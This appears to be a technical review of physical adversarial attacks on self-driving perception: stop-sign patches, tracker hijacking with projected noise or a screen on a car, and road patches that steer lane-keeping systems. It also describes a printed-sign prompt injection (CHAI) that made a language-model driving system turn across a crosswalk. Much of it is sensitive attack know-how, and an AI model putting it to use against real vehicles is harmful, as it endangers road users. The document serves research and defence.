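### A sign shown for one second

The team then investigated why the attacks failed so often. An experimenter showed the stationary car an unaltered sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, then took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, the car drove past the place where the sign had been. If C2 was still displaying a stop sign and removed it on passing that place, it had stored the sign and its position in memory. A speed limit had been stored if it appeared on the display just as the car passed.

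C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a one-second display and a 60-second gap. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds, so these cars use spatial memorisation. C1 did not keep the sign in any run.

| Car and sign | Sign still in memory after 20–60 s | Hiding attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
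| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Such a memory is sensible for a driver display because a speed limit still applies once the sign is behind the car and out of the camera's view, and a lorry may block the view of a stop sign at any point on the approach. It also means that a single stored detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack or to make an appearing attack succeed, even if the attacker projects the sign only briefly.

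### From success per frame to success per approach

The team turned this reasoning into two formulas, so that researchers without access to a fleet of cars can estimate the effect of memory from ordinary detector tests. Suppose a car can read an unaltered sign from a distance d. Researchers divide d into n equal stretches and measure the per-frame success rate of the attack in each, f₁ to fₙ. The car moves at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, during which it covers a distance vt. The approach therefore contains

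m = d/(vt)

memorisation segments. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), with d = 30 m and t = 0.5 s, each segment is 7.8 m long and m is 3.8.

A hiding attack must succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, its chance of success is the product of the success rates in all m of them. The stretches in which researchers measured the attack rarely match the memorisation segments, but on average each stretch contains m/n = d/(nvt) of them. The team uses the measured rate fᵢ for every segment inside stretch i, so that stretch contributes fᵢ multiplied by itself d/(nvt) times. The score for the whole approach is

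SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)).

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. Its chance of failing in one segment of stretch i is 1 − fᵢ. Multiplying these chances in the same way gives the probability that the false sign never enters the memory, and subtracting that from one gives

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)).

An attack that succeeds in 50% of frames at every distance, on an approach with five segments, scores 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, as a hiding attack and 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, as an appearing attack. An average over all frames would give 50% in both cases. For equal success rates, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one.

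If an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, its average is again 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%. A hiding attack's success is limited by the part of the approach where it works worst, while an appearing attack needs to work well in only one part.

Software can defeat an attack that hides a sign by restoring detection in just one segment, while a defence against false signs has to work in every segment.

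### Old attacks, new scores

The team reprinted the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 m, testing each on the detector used in its original paper. The team then calculated SysHA.

| Attack and detector | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
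| SIB, YOLOv3 | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 loses most of its score between 5 and 15 m, and FTE between 10 and 20 m. SIB is not very weak at any distance, but its 57% between 5 and 10 m still lowers its score considerably.

Scores for appearing attacks move in the opposite direction. The paper that introduced SIB also contains an appearing attack, which fooled the paper's own detector in only 29.1% of frames, about a third of the hiding attack's per-frame average. Its SysAA score is 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's 45.1%.

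The new scores also change how much technical refinements appear to help. One refinement places a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances, so that a false stop sign works over a wider range. Adding it to the appearing version of RP2 raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked in every frame between 5 and 10 m.

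The team repeated the hiding tests with six other detectors to imitate a transfer attack. The per-frame rate averaged 39.1% and SysHA averaged 12.6%. The team compares the SysHA average with the 6.67% measured on the cars and concludes that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on them.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The comparison between cars gives little support to this explanation. None of the six stop-sign patterns worked on C1, which did not keep signs in memory, while two worked on C2, which did. But C2 remembered both kinds of sign, and only stop-sign patterns succeeded against it. The differences must therefore come from something else, most likely the detectors. The team could not examine the software, but suggests that C2's manufacturer may have adjusted the detector to avoid false alarms or tuned it separately for each sign.

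A pattern that never fools the car's detector fails with or without memory, and this may explain many of the 28 failures. To distinguish these from failures caused by memory, researchers would need the detector's output for each frame, or a car whose memory they could switch off. The scoring rule for stop signs makes this even harder. If an attack counts as failed when the car displays the sign even briefly before reaching it, then one correct detection is enough to make the attack fail, even in a car without memory.

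The transfer results also suggest that the choice of detector matters a great deal. RP2's SysHA was 14.5% on the six other detectors, more than double its 6.6% on YOLOv2, although its per-frame average was lower (42.6% against 56.8%). This is probably because the pattern fooled some of the six at nearly all distances and others hardly at all, which is similar to the all-or-nothing results on the cars.

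The independence assumption has a large effect on the scores. Neighbouring segments, like neighbouring frames, tend to give the same result. In the extreme case, an attack with a 50% success rate works in either all five segments or none. The hiding and appearing attacks then both succeed 50% of the time, and the gap between 3.1% and 96.9% disappears. Real approaches lie between full independence and this extreme, so SysHA tends to be too low for hiding attacks and SysAA too high for appearing attacks.

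The formulas also treat the attack's success rate per frame as its chance of success over a whole segment. At 20 frames a second, a half-second segment contains ten frames. An attack that hides the sign in half of the frames will almost always fail over that segment if the car stores a sign after one detection, and almost always succeed if the car needs ten detections in a row. It is not known which rule the cars follow.

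No one outside the manufacturers knows the memorisation time t. The experiment showed only that one second is enough for a stationary car with a clear view of a real sign. The team therefore averaged its scores over all values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For SIB's hiding attack at 35 mph, the formula gives 74% if t is one second, 55% if it is half a second and 5% if it is a tenth. The published 45.1% is an average across this range and does not describe any particular car.

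Speed matters for the same reason. Suppose a car can read a sign from 40 m and needs one second to store it, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each one-second segment. At 35 mph, the approach has 2.6 segments and the attack works 76% of the time, while at 5 mph it has 18 segments and the attack works 15% of the time. The tests on the roof were therefore much harder for the attacker than ordinary driving would be, and some of the patterns that failed there might work on a road. The two successful patterns hid the sign from C2 throughout the slow approach on all six drives, so either they fooled its detector almost perfectly or the segments were far from independent.

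### What the display leaves out

The study measured only what the four cars showed on their dashboards. A wrong display counts as a system-level effect, but the driver can still see the real sign. The danger is greater if the software acts on its own reading, as some of Tesla's does, but the study did not test whether any car braked or changed speed.

SysHA is too strict for a vehicle that brakes by itself, because it counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any distance, even in the last few metres. At 35 mph, even hard braking takes about 20 m, so a car that stored a stop sign at 10 m would display it correctly but still overrun the line. RP2's weakest results were all within 15 m of the sign, where detection would come too late for a car at that speed to stop in time.

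SysAA can overstate an attack's effectiveness in the same way. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* compared false stop signs in simulation. The car stopped in all ten runs for the paper's own pattern, DiffSign, but in none for SIB's, which worked only from about 15 m. Yet the same kind of SIB attack has a SysAA of 87.6%. To cause a stop, an attack must work over a stretch of road that is far enough from the sign.

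The DiffSign study also tested two production cars from unnamed leading brands. DiffSign uses an image generator to make patterns that resemble advertisements or graffiti. The researchers drove each car past the patterns ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a stored sign could not count as a new success. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of drives.

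This rate is much higher than the hiding attacks achieved, as expected from the asymmetry. But DiffSign also transfers better between detectors. In digital tests, it fooled eight of them in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack. The researchers did not try SIB's pattern on the cars, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to memory. As in the tests on the roof, they recorded only the display, and the unwanted stops occurred in simulation. Simulated stops also have other causes. In *Dynamic Deception*, pedestrians carried the patterns, and the pedestrians' presence itself made the car slow down.

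### Cars that changed speed

An older test had the clearest effect on a production car's motion. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign and tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. MIT Technology Review reported that the cars' camera, a Mobileye EyeQ3, read the limit as 85 mph and that both cars sped up.

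The sticker attack worked only when the driver switched on an assistance function in a certain sequence as the car encountered the altered sign (Fortune, 2020). Manufacturers were also adding map data that would supply the correct speed limit, and Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras handled these cases. The test therefore shows that a misread sign could make a production car accelerate, but it is weak evidence about cars sold today.

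Map data would not have helped the four cars on the parking roof, because maps would not include a sign that researchers had put there for an afternoon. The team also found no evidence that the brands it tested combine camera readings with map data. On a public road, a car that combined the two could reject a false speed limit or display a real one that an attacker had hidden. It would still need a rule for following temporary limits at roadworks, where the map is out of date.

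The team discusses, but did not test, how a car's memory would affect an attack that changes one sign into another. If the car keeps the first reading it stores, the attack has to work at long range, where the sign is small in the image. If each new reading replaces the last, the result for a speed limit sign depends on what the car reads in the final stretch before it. For a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate.

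Some newer sign attacks have not been tested under these conditions. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) place the pattern along the edge of a traffic sign and leave the number or symbol visible, so that drivers are less likely to notice it. They report success rates of up to 90%. However, they attacked classifiers rather than detectors, and their physical tests used printed signs photographed from several distances and angles. These results do not show whether the attack lasts long enough to prevent a car from storing the correct sign in memory.

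Other recent work does not use traffic signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack from researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that uses written commands against driving systems built on language models. In tests with one such system, DriveLM, it succeeded 81.8% of the time. In one example, the command "Turn left" made the model choose to turn across a pedestrian crossing, although it had detected people on it. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that colour alone could determine whether the attack worked. DriveLM ignored "Proceed" in black on neon green but obeyed it in yellow on a darker green. The researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and Ismail does not consider the attack a danger to existing vehicles yet. A full-size car would also have to read the words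 from far enough away to act on them.

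## Shifting a tracked vehicle with a few altered frames

In the attacks described so far, a driving system's memory mostly protects the vehicle, because an attacker has to keep an object hidden until the system's memory of it expires. But a tracker stores each object's velocity as well as its position. An attacker who falsifies the velocity can separate a track from its object within a few frames, and the tracker then keeps applying the false velocity after the attack stops. Jia and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019 and named it tracker hijacking.

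### One displaced detection

In each frame, a Kalman-filter tracker predicts an object's position, matches it to a detection and corrects its estimate. The predicted position x′ is the last position x plus the velocity v, in pixels per frame:

x′ = x + v.

The usual measure for matching is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU is below a threshold, the boxes don't match, so a detection has to fall within a certain distance of the prediction, called the matching gate. A matching detection at position z then corrects both position and velocity:

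x = x′ + α(z − x′), and v increases by β(z − x′).

The weights α and β depend largely on the filter's assumed level of detection noise. When that level is low, the weights are large and a single detection can change the track considerably.

Suppose the car ahead is 18 m away, appears 100 pixels wide and keeps its distance, so its true position and velocity are both 0. Let α be 0.75, β 0.5 and the IoU threshold 0.3. Two boxes of this size, offset sideways by d pixels, have an IoU of (100 − d)/(100 + d), so the gate extends 54 pixels to either side. In frame 1, the attacker erases the real box and creates a false one 50 pixels to the right. The detector then works normally again.

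| Frame | Predicted position | Detected position | IoU | Position after update | Velocity after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (altered) | 0 | 50 | 0.33 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 0 | 0.23, no match | 62.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 0 | 0.07, no match | 87.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 112.5 | 0 | 0, no match | 112.5 | 25 |
| 7 | 187.5 | 0 | 0, no match | 187.5 | 25 |

From frame 2 onwards, the detector finds the car in the right place, but the detection no longer matches the track, so nothing corrects the track's false velocity. With H = 4, the tracker starts a new track for the real car in frame 5. With R = 6, it drops the false track after frame 7, when that track is 3.4 m to the side, about the width of a lane.

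Jia and colleagues describe two uses of this shift. In a move-out attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, so the vehicle behind may hit that car. In a move-in attack, a parked car seems to pull out, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The move-out attack depends on H, the number of new detections that must accumulate before the real car reappears, and the move-in attack depends on R, the number of frames the false car can last.

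In the example, the real car has no track for three frames, or 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 2.5 m in that time, so a single brief hijack causes a collision only if there is almost no distance to spare. A long R doesn't guarantee a long obstruction, because the false track moves sideways at 9 m/s and would cross a whole lane in 0.4 seconds.

The attacker must also shift the detection by the right amount. A shift of more than 54 pixels falls outside the gate, and a shift of less than 43 gives the track so little velocity that the real car matches it again in the next frame. The usable range is therefore 11 pixels wide, or about 20 cm at the car, and it shrinks to 5 pixels at twice the distance. If the attacker also hides the car for three frames after the shift, shifts of 20 to 54 pixels work, because the track keeps moving in the meantime. Hiding the car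 also helps against a filter that gives detections less weight. With α = 0.51 and β = 0.18, one displaced detection is never enough by itself, but one followed by three hidden frames works if the shift is at least 44 pixels.

### Three frames on recorded video

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos. Ten clips showed a parked car for a move-in attack, and ten showed a car ahead for a move-out attack. The researchers digitally altered a small area on the back of each car and counted an attack as successful if detections of the car no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped.

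This took two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, the success rate was close to 100% for both R = 60, H = 6 and R = 5, H = 2. An attack that only hid the car, for fewer than R frames, succeeded in at most about 25% of cases. Those successes occurred because the vehicle's heading sometimes changed while the car was hidden, which made the tracker's prediction wrong.

A single altered frame was enough in 10 of 20 clips (50%) at one noise setting and 6 (30%) at a lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. A parked car already drifts outwards in the image as the vehicle approaches, so a false velocity towards the road separates the track from the car more quickly.

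### Projecting noise onto the street

The first physical version attacked a different kind of tracker, the Siamese tracker, which compares a stored picture of one object with each new image and produces a heatmap of where the object probably is. It follows appearance, so a false velocity alone wouldn't mislead it. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) presented AttrackZone, which projects faint noise patterns onto nearby surfaces to move the hot area of the map away from the object.

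The attacker needs a view close to that of the victim's camera, for example from a drone, and a projector on a drone or another vehicle. Software identifies the surfaces in this view that can carry a projection, such as walls, roads and cars, and excludes the sky and glass. In the tests, the team drove a truck or a saloon car in front of the victim vehicle. The street tests took place at night on quiet residential roads.

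When the team knew the route and prepared the patterns in advance, the attack succeeded 89% of the time. When a laptop generated them during the drive, it could produce only about 2.5 patterns a second, and the success rate fell to 80.8%. The live tests consisted of 22 vehicle attacks.

Most successful attacks took 10 to 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds, which is much longer than Jia and colleagues' attack needed. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 5 to 50 m in that time, although the paper gives no speeds or distances for its own tests. The noise covered about 62% of the camera's image on average. Other light, such as the leading car's tail lights, caused half of the failures with prepared patterns by washing out the projection. Changes in the scene, such as another car passing, caused the rest. In daylight, the attacker would need a much more powerful projector.

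The experiments used moving vehicles, but the researchers ran the trackers on the victim's video and measured where the bounding box ended up. No vehicle braked or crashed because of the attack. Each tracker also follows only one object, while self-driving systems usually follow many. Muller and colleagues expect the method to work on a system that runs one Siamese tracker per object, but they did not test this.

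### A screen on the back of a car

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the hijacking of multi-object trackers to physical attacks. The attack first searches for the spot on the car's rear where a patch most influences the detector. It then shifts the desired box step by step in the attack direction and keeps the last position still inside the matching gate. The patch has to erase the real box and create one at that position. In a digital test, a patch in the chosen spot succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 20% for a random spot on the rear.

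In the 2024 version of the study, the team fixed a printed patch about 74 cm wide to a saloon car and filmed the car in and on top of a parking structure. They ran Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker on the videos and reported that the attack succeeded in 31 of 40 clips (77.5%).

The version published in 2025 replaces the print with a 32-inch screen, and Ma and colleagues now call printed patches insufficient. The Kalman example suggests why. If a patch constantly displaced the box by 50 pixels, the track would settle 50 pixels to the side with no sideways velocity, and the real box would still match when the patch stopped working. The attack needs a sudden change, so the screen plays an ordinary advertisement containing one frame that displaces the car's box and three that hide it.

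The team filmed the screen from a car approaching at constant speed, along four lines about 1 m apart, in three lighting conditions and against six backgrounds. They recorded five clips for each of the 72 combinations. The attack succeeded 79% of the time overall, with 87% under cloud, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare. Average success also varied with the angle, from 61% on one move-out line to 88% on one move-in line. The team rebuilt Jia and colleagues' method for making patches, which never succeeded in these tests and succeeded only about 21% of the time in digital ones. Ma and colleagues say that the original near-100% result came from specifying the false boxes by hand. If so, it shows what happens to a tracker once an attacker controls the detector's output, but not that a patch can provide that control.

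The tracker again ran on recorded video, and the published study doesn't give the speed of the filming car. To estimate the effect on driving, the team fed displacements based on these tests into Apollo in a simulator. The study's introduction and conclusion give an average of 84.4% for collisions and unnecessary emergency stops, but its detailed results give 77.5%.

Move-out attacks often failed at 10 km/h because the effect could wear off before the vehicle reached the car ahead. Move-in attacks succeeded less often at high speed because the vehicle could pass the parked car before its false track had moved far enough into the lane. At 70 km/h, on the line farthest to the side, the average displacement from the physical tests was too small to trigger braking.

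The attack can also fail because the screen and the camera run at different rates. A screen that shows 30 frames a second displays each for 33 ms, but a camera that takes 20 images a second records one only every 50 ms, so it can miss the single frame that displaces the box. If it does, the three hiding frames leave the track on its old course, and the tracker matches it to the real car again afterwards. The attacker also has to play the sequence while the vehicle is at a distance and angle for which the patch was made. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector in detail, knows the tracker's matching threshold and can film the road beforehand. However, the patch has to work only briefly, rather than over the whole approach like a patch on a stop sign.

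*FlyTrap* (2025) tested its attack on a moving system that reacted to it, but not on a road vehicle. The attack targets single-object trackers in machines that follow a chosen target. It shrinks the box around the target, which draws the machine closer, and the box can keep shrinking as the distance falls. Moderate success rates on recordings were enough to affect the machine's movement in physical tests. The feedback between box size and distance helps an attacker pull a follower closer, but it is weak evidence about a car that passes the attacker once.

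### Newer trackers, consistency checks and other sensors

Newer trackers are still vulnerable. On 40 recorded clips, Ma and colleagues hijacked BoT-SORT, ByteTrack and StrongSORT in 97.5% to 100% of cases. Hijacking Apollo's tracker took slightly longer, at 3.2 frames on average. StrongSORT also compares what objects look like, which could in principle match the car to its original track again. This probably helped little because the false box still covers much of the same car, and because such trackers usually compare appearance only near the predicted position. Of the 15 best-ranked trackers with public code on a standard benchmark, 87% create and delete tracks in the way the attack exploits.

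Other defences check whether a track makes sense over time. PercepGuard tests whether an object moves like others of its class. Ma and colleagues' attack evaded it in 98.8% of cases, since a car that drifts sideways still moves like a car. PhySense also considers an object's features and its interactions with other objects, and the attack evaded it in 89% of cases. VOGUES compares tracking with an estimate of the object's pose. It raised false alarms in 95% of normal cases when Ma and colleagues applied it to many objects at once, a use its developers had not evaluated. Ma and colleagues ran all these tests on their own attack, so a defender who adapted the checks to hijacking might do better.

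A limit on acceleration might catch crude versions of this attack. In the worked example, the car would have to reach 9 m/s sideways within a twentieth of a second, which no car can do. But detected boxes also jump in normal driving, so a strict limit would reject correct detections. An attacker can also divide the movement into smaller steps. Muller and colleagues did this for AttrackZone and discarded any noise pattern whose effect a Kalman filter would have corrected.

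Protecting the detector is another option. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) argues that established defences for detectors can also mitigate the existing attacks on trackers. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, blurring the image stopped only some of the attacks and made normal detection worse. The 2025 paper also proposes an attack that uses an object's movement to confuse the identities of tracked objects, which a defence against patches would not address.

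Combining sensors offers better protection, depending on which sensor has priority. When Apollo's fusion relied mainly on the camera, Ma and colleagues' attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated cases, but when it relied mainly on LiDAR, the LiDAR often corrected the error. In Muller and colleagues' example, the LiDAR still registered the object in its original place. Neither physical attack changes what a LiDAR measures, so a stack that requires LiDAR to confirm a car's position should resist both. For vehicles that rely on cameras alone, which lack this check, Ma and colleagues suggest handling unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by taking the tracker's confidence into account. This would remove false tracks sooner, but it would also make the system lose real cars sooner when something briefly blocks the view.

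## Road patches against lane-keeping systems

A lane-keeping system steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. To mislead it, an attacker has to bend the lane lines that the software detects over many consecutive frames, because a car can't swerve within one. The camera turns with the car, so the attack also has to work on the changed views that it causes.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked lane-keeping systems with the Dirty Road Patch, a printed sheet that looks like a stained road repair. They tested it on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works in more than 80 car models, and assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the software.

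### Why one frame is not enough

In openpilot, a neural network finds the left and right lane lines, and a controller plans a path midway between them and calculates a steering angle. The steering wheel turns towards that angle by at most 0.25° every 10 ms, or 1.25° between two camera images. Sato and colleagues calculate that even if the network is fooled and the controller calculates an angle of 90°, a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) moves sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next image.

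The deviation grows quickly if the error persists. Suppose the steering wheel turns from straight ahead at its maximum rate ω, which is 25° (0.44 radians) per second. After t seconds, the front wheels have turned by ωt/k, where k is the steering ratio, and the car's path has a curvature of ωt/(kw), where w is the distance between the axles. Multiplying by v² gives the sideways acceleration, and integrating twice gives the sideways movement:

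y = v²ωt³/(6kw).

With a steering ratio of k = 15 and a wheelbase of w = 2.7 m, which are typical of a family car, a car at 45 mph has moved 9 cm sideways after 10 camera images and 73 cm after 20. The patch therefore has to work for most of a second, while the car turns and drifts across the lane.

A road patch is harder to design than a patch for a stop sign because the camera's later views depend on how well the patch worked in the earlier ones. The sizes at which a stop sign appears during an approach depend only on the car's path, which the patch doesn't change until the car fails to brake. Expectation over Transformation doesn't account for the effect of a road patch on later views.

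Sato and colleagues instead model the whole drive. They start with a recording of the target road, convert each image to a view from above and insert the patch. They then run openpilot on the first image and use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the steering would take the car. They shift and rotate the next image to match. They repeat this for the whole sequence, then adjust the patch using all the images together and start again. They can't optimise the steering angle directly through the controller's calculations, so they optimise the bend in the planned path.

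They compared this method with a patch optimised for random views of a single frame, and with a solid white line drawn across the same area. They tried many versions of each alternative and counted only the best one. The table shows how often the simulated car left its lane in time.

| Length of the patch area | Dirty Road Patch | Single-frame patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
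| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

### A flat patch seen from a low camera

The patch area was 5.4 m wide, wider than a 3.6 m highway lane, with the original lane lines redrawn on top. In the main tests, it was 24 to 36 m long and began 7 m ahead of the car.

A camera mounted at height h above a flat road shows a point at distance D about fh/D pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a patch that extends from 7 to 43 m ahead, the nearest 5 m take up as much of the image's height as the remaining 31 m. The car also drives over the part that appears largest in the image first. At 45 mph, it covers about 18 m in the 0.9 seconds that a typical attack took, which puts it 11 m past the near edge. A 12 m patch is almost out of view by then, which probably explains much of its lower success rate.

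An attack counted as successful once the car's path differed from its normal path by

(lane width − car width)/2,

the distance at which a centred car touches the lane line. For the Toyota RAV4 in the recordings, this is 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a narrower local road. Touching the line is not yet a collision, but a car in the next lane or a barrier may be close.

### Two and a half seconds to react

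The car also had to reach the line within 2.5 seconds. Sato and colleagues took this limit from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance and the American National Safety Council use three seconds, so the researchers chose the value that gives the attacker the least time.

All of these figures describe braking in ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues argue that a driver who has handed steering to the car takes about as long to retake the wheel as an ordinary driver takes to start braking, and perhaps longer. In a simulator study they cite, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that occurred 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. But a driver with both hands on the wheel would feel it turn, and could resist sooner than someone who has to see the danger first.

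The driver might also notice the patch before it takes effect. In an online survey, the researchers showed 100 people images of an approach on a local road and asked when they would take over. With the standard patch, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car left the lane, about the same as with a clean road repair. None of the participants was in a moving car, however.

### Recorded drives, a simulator, a paper road and a Toyota

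Sato and colleagues ran four kinds of test, each of which covered a different part of the attack.

| Test | Input to the driving system | Did steering change the next image? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Recorded images with a digital patch | Yes | Car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of cases, after about 0.9 s on average |
| Driving simulator | Computer-generated images with a 70 m patch | Yes | Collision in all 360 runs |
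| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Camera images of a printed patch | No, the camera stood still | Steering of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | False lane lines replayed from the simulator | No, the lines were fixed in advance | Car hit cardboard boxes in all 10 runs, and in none without the attack |

The 80 scenarios came from 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right for each clip. The researchers made a new patch for each scenario and tested it on the same recording, so the success rates apply when the attacker has predicted the conditions almost exactly. When they added errors that put the car an average of 1 m away from its predicted position, 95% of the attacks still worked. Patches made for one version of openpilot worked on two others 63% of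 the time on average.

The recorded tests began with the patch only 7 m away, so they left out the approach, when a distant view of the patch could already affect the steering. The simulator tests included it. The car started 50 or 100 m from the patch at various positions in its lane, moved towards the centre, and then swerved into a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck.

Researchers used the paper road to test whether a real camera could pick up the printed pattern. The steering angle stayed between 20° and 25° to the left as the light varied from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly from dusk to a dull midday. The test did not cover bright sunlight, which is about 100 times stronger than that upper limit, or motion blur, because the camera was stationary.

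The Camry test, run at 28 mph (45 km/h), shows how a real car responds when its lane detector fails in this way. The lane departure warning gave no alert because it relied on the same false lines. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. The brake's failure is weaker evidence because the cardboard boxes used as obstacles reflect radar poorly, so the system may not have detected them.

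No test combined a printed patch, a full-size moving car and steering that responded to the camera's images. Sato and colleagues had no access to a private test track, and openpilot would not engage below 28 mph on their car. They therefore used only simulation to test the link between steering and the next image, which is the main idea behind their method.

### Stickers at a crossroads

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S with 2018 software, including some with real markings on a real road. The researchers first tried to make the car lose a lane line. Patches around the line worked, but the researchers thought a driver would notice them. They concluded that the lane detector was robust to this kind of attack, probably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and hidden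 lines.

They then exploited this sensitivity to faint lines by putting a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, where the painted lines stop. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The report gives no speed for this test.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, used the same car model and software version, and several of them worked at the same laboratory. They extracted the lane detector's input and output from the car's computer and used a search algorithm to find markings that were hard for people to see but produced a strong false line. In the detection tests, white strips 1 cm wide were enough to produce a false line, and a single strip worked best when it was between 5 and 12 m ahead of the car. At a crossroads, the car followed such markings at an average of just over 40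 km/h, moved 5.1 m to the side and continued in the oncoming lane.

Jing and colleagues state that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that a driver needs to react to an unexpected event. They derived this time from the car's speed, and it can't be right for a car that starts out driving straight. Moving 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds takes an average acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s², which is already a sharp turn, the same movement takes 1.8 seconds. An attentive driver could begin to respond in that time, but the car would already have moved up to 2.7 m sideways if the driver took 1.35 seconds to react.

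The full Dirty Road Patch takes about 0.9 seconds, which is still less than the shorter reaction times, but smaller patches take longer. When Sato and colleagues covered only eight fifteenths of the area, 94% of attacks met the 2.5-second limit, but they took 1.28 seconds on average. With six fifteenths, the average was 1.63 seconds, so many of these attacks would fail against a driver who reacts in 1.35 seconds.

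The stickers exploited a gap in the road markings, whereas the Dirty Road Patch overrode real lines that were still visible. This difference explains why a few thin strips misled the Tesla while Sato and colleagues' drawn lines rarely worked over 12 m. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) nevertheless treats drawn lines as the more serious weakness because they are so easy to put down.

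Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the markings could change the car's behaviour. It stressed that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan for a fix. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reported that a spokesperson had called the earlier attack unrealistic.

### Good lane scores and poor steering

Developers usually judge lane detectors on single images. The standard accuracy score is the share of points on a detected line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) points out that this score treats all errors alike. An error close to the car affects steering more than one far away, and an error in the car's own lane matters more than one in the next lane. If both detected lines are slightly off but parallel to the real ones,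 the car may still drive normally.

They therefore simulated the steering and measured the car's largest distance from the lane centre,

max |Lₜ − Cₜ|,

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t and Cₜ is that of the lane centre. They compared this measure with the standard scores for four types of lane detector. In normal driving, the correlations were −0.55 or stronger, which Sato and Chen take to mean that recent gains in the standard scores may have made driving worse. That reading requires a driving measure on which higher values are better, since a negative correlation with the raw distance would mean that better scores go with better driving.

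Under attack, the correlation between the standard scores and lane-keeping was at most 0.08, whether positive or negative, and not statistically significant. The scores therefore barely indicated which detector would keep an attacked car in its lane. In the attack examples, SCNN always scored higher than PolyLaneNet but steered the car farther from the centre. A measure that needs less computation, which simulates the effect of one image and assumes correct detection afterwards, did better, with correlations of at least 0.38. It could help developers during training, but it can't show how a patch's effect builds up over several images.

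### End-to-end models, driver monitoring and maps

The Tesla tests used software from 2018, and the openpilot tests used versions from 2019 or earlier. These results don't show whether a car sold in 2026 would follow the same patch or stickers.

An end-to-end model has no separate lane detector whose lines an attacker could bend, so the Dirty Road Patch would need a different optimisation target. The model's steering still affects the camera's next images. Lambertenghi and colleagues and *ReasonBreak* also found that errors on recordings are a poor guide to how such models drive. A patch for an end-to-end model would therefore still have to be designed and tested over a whole sequence of images.

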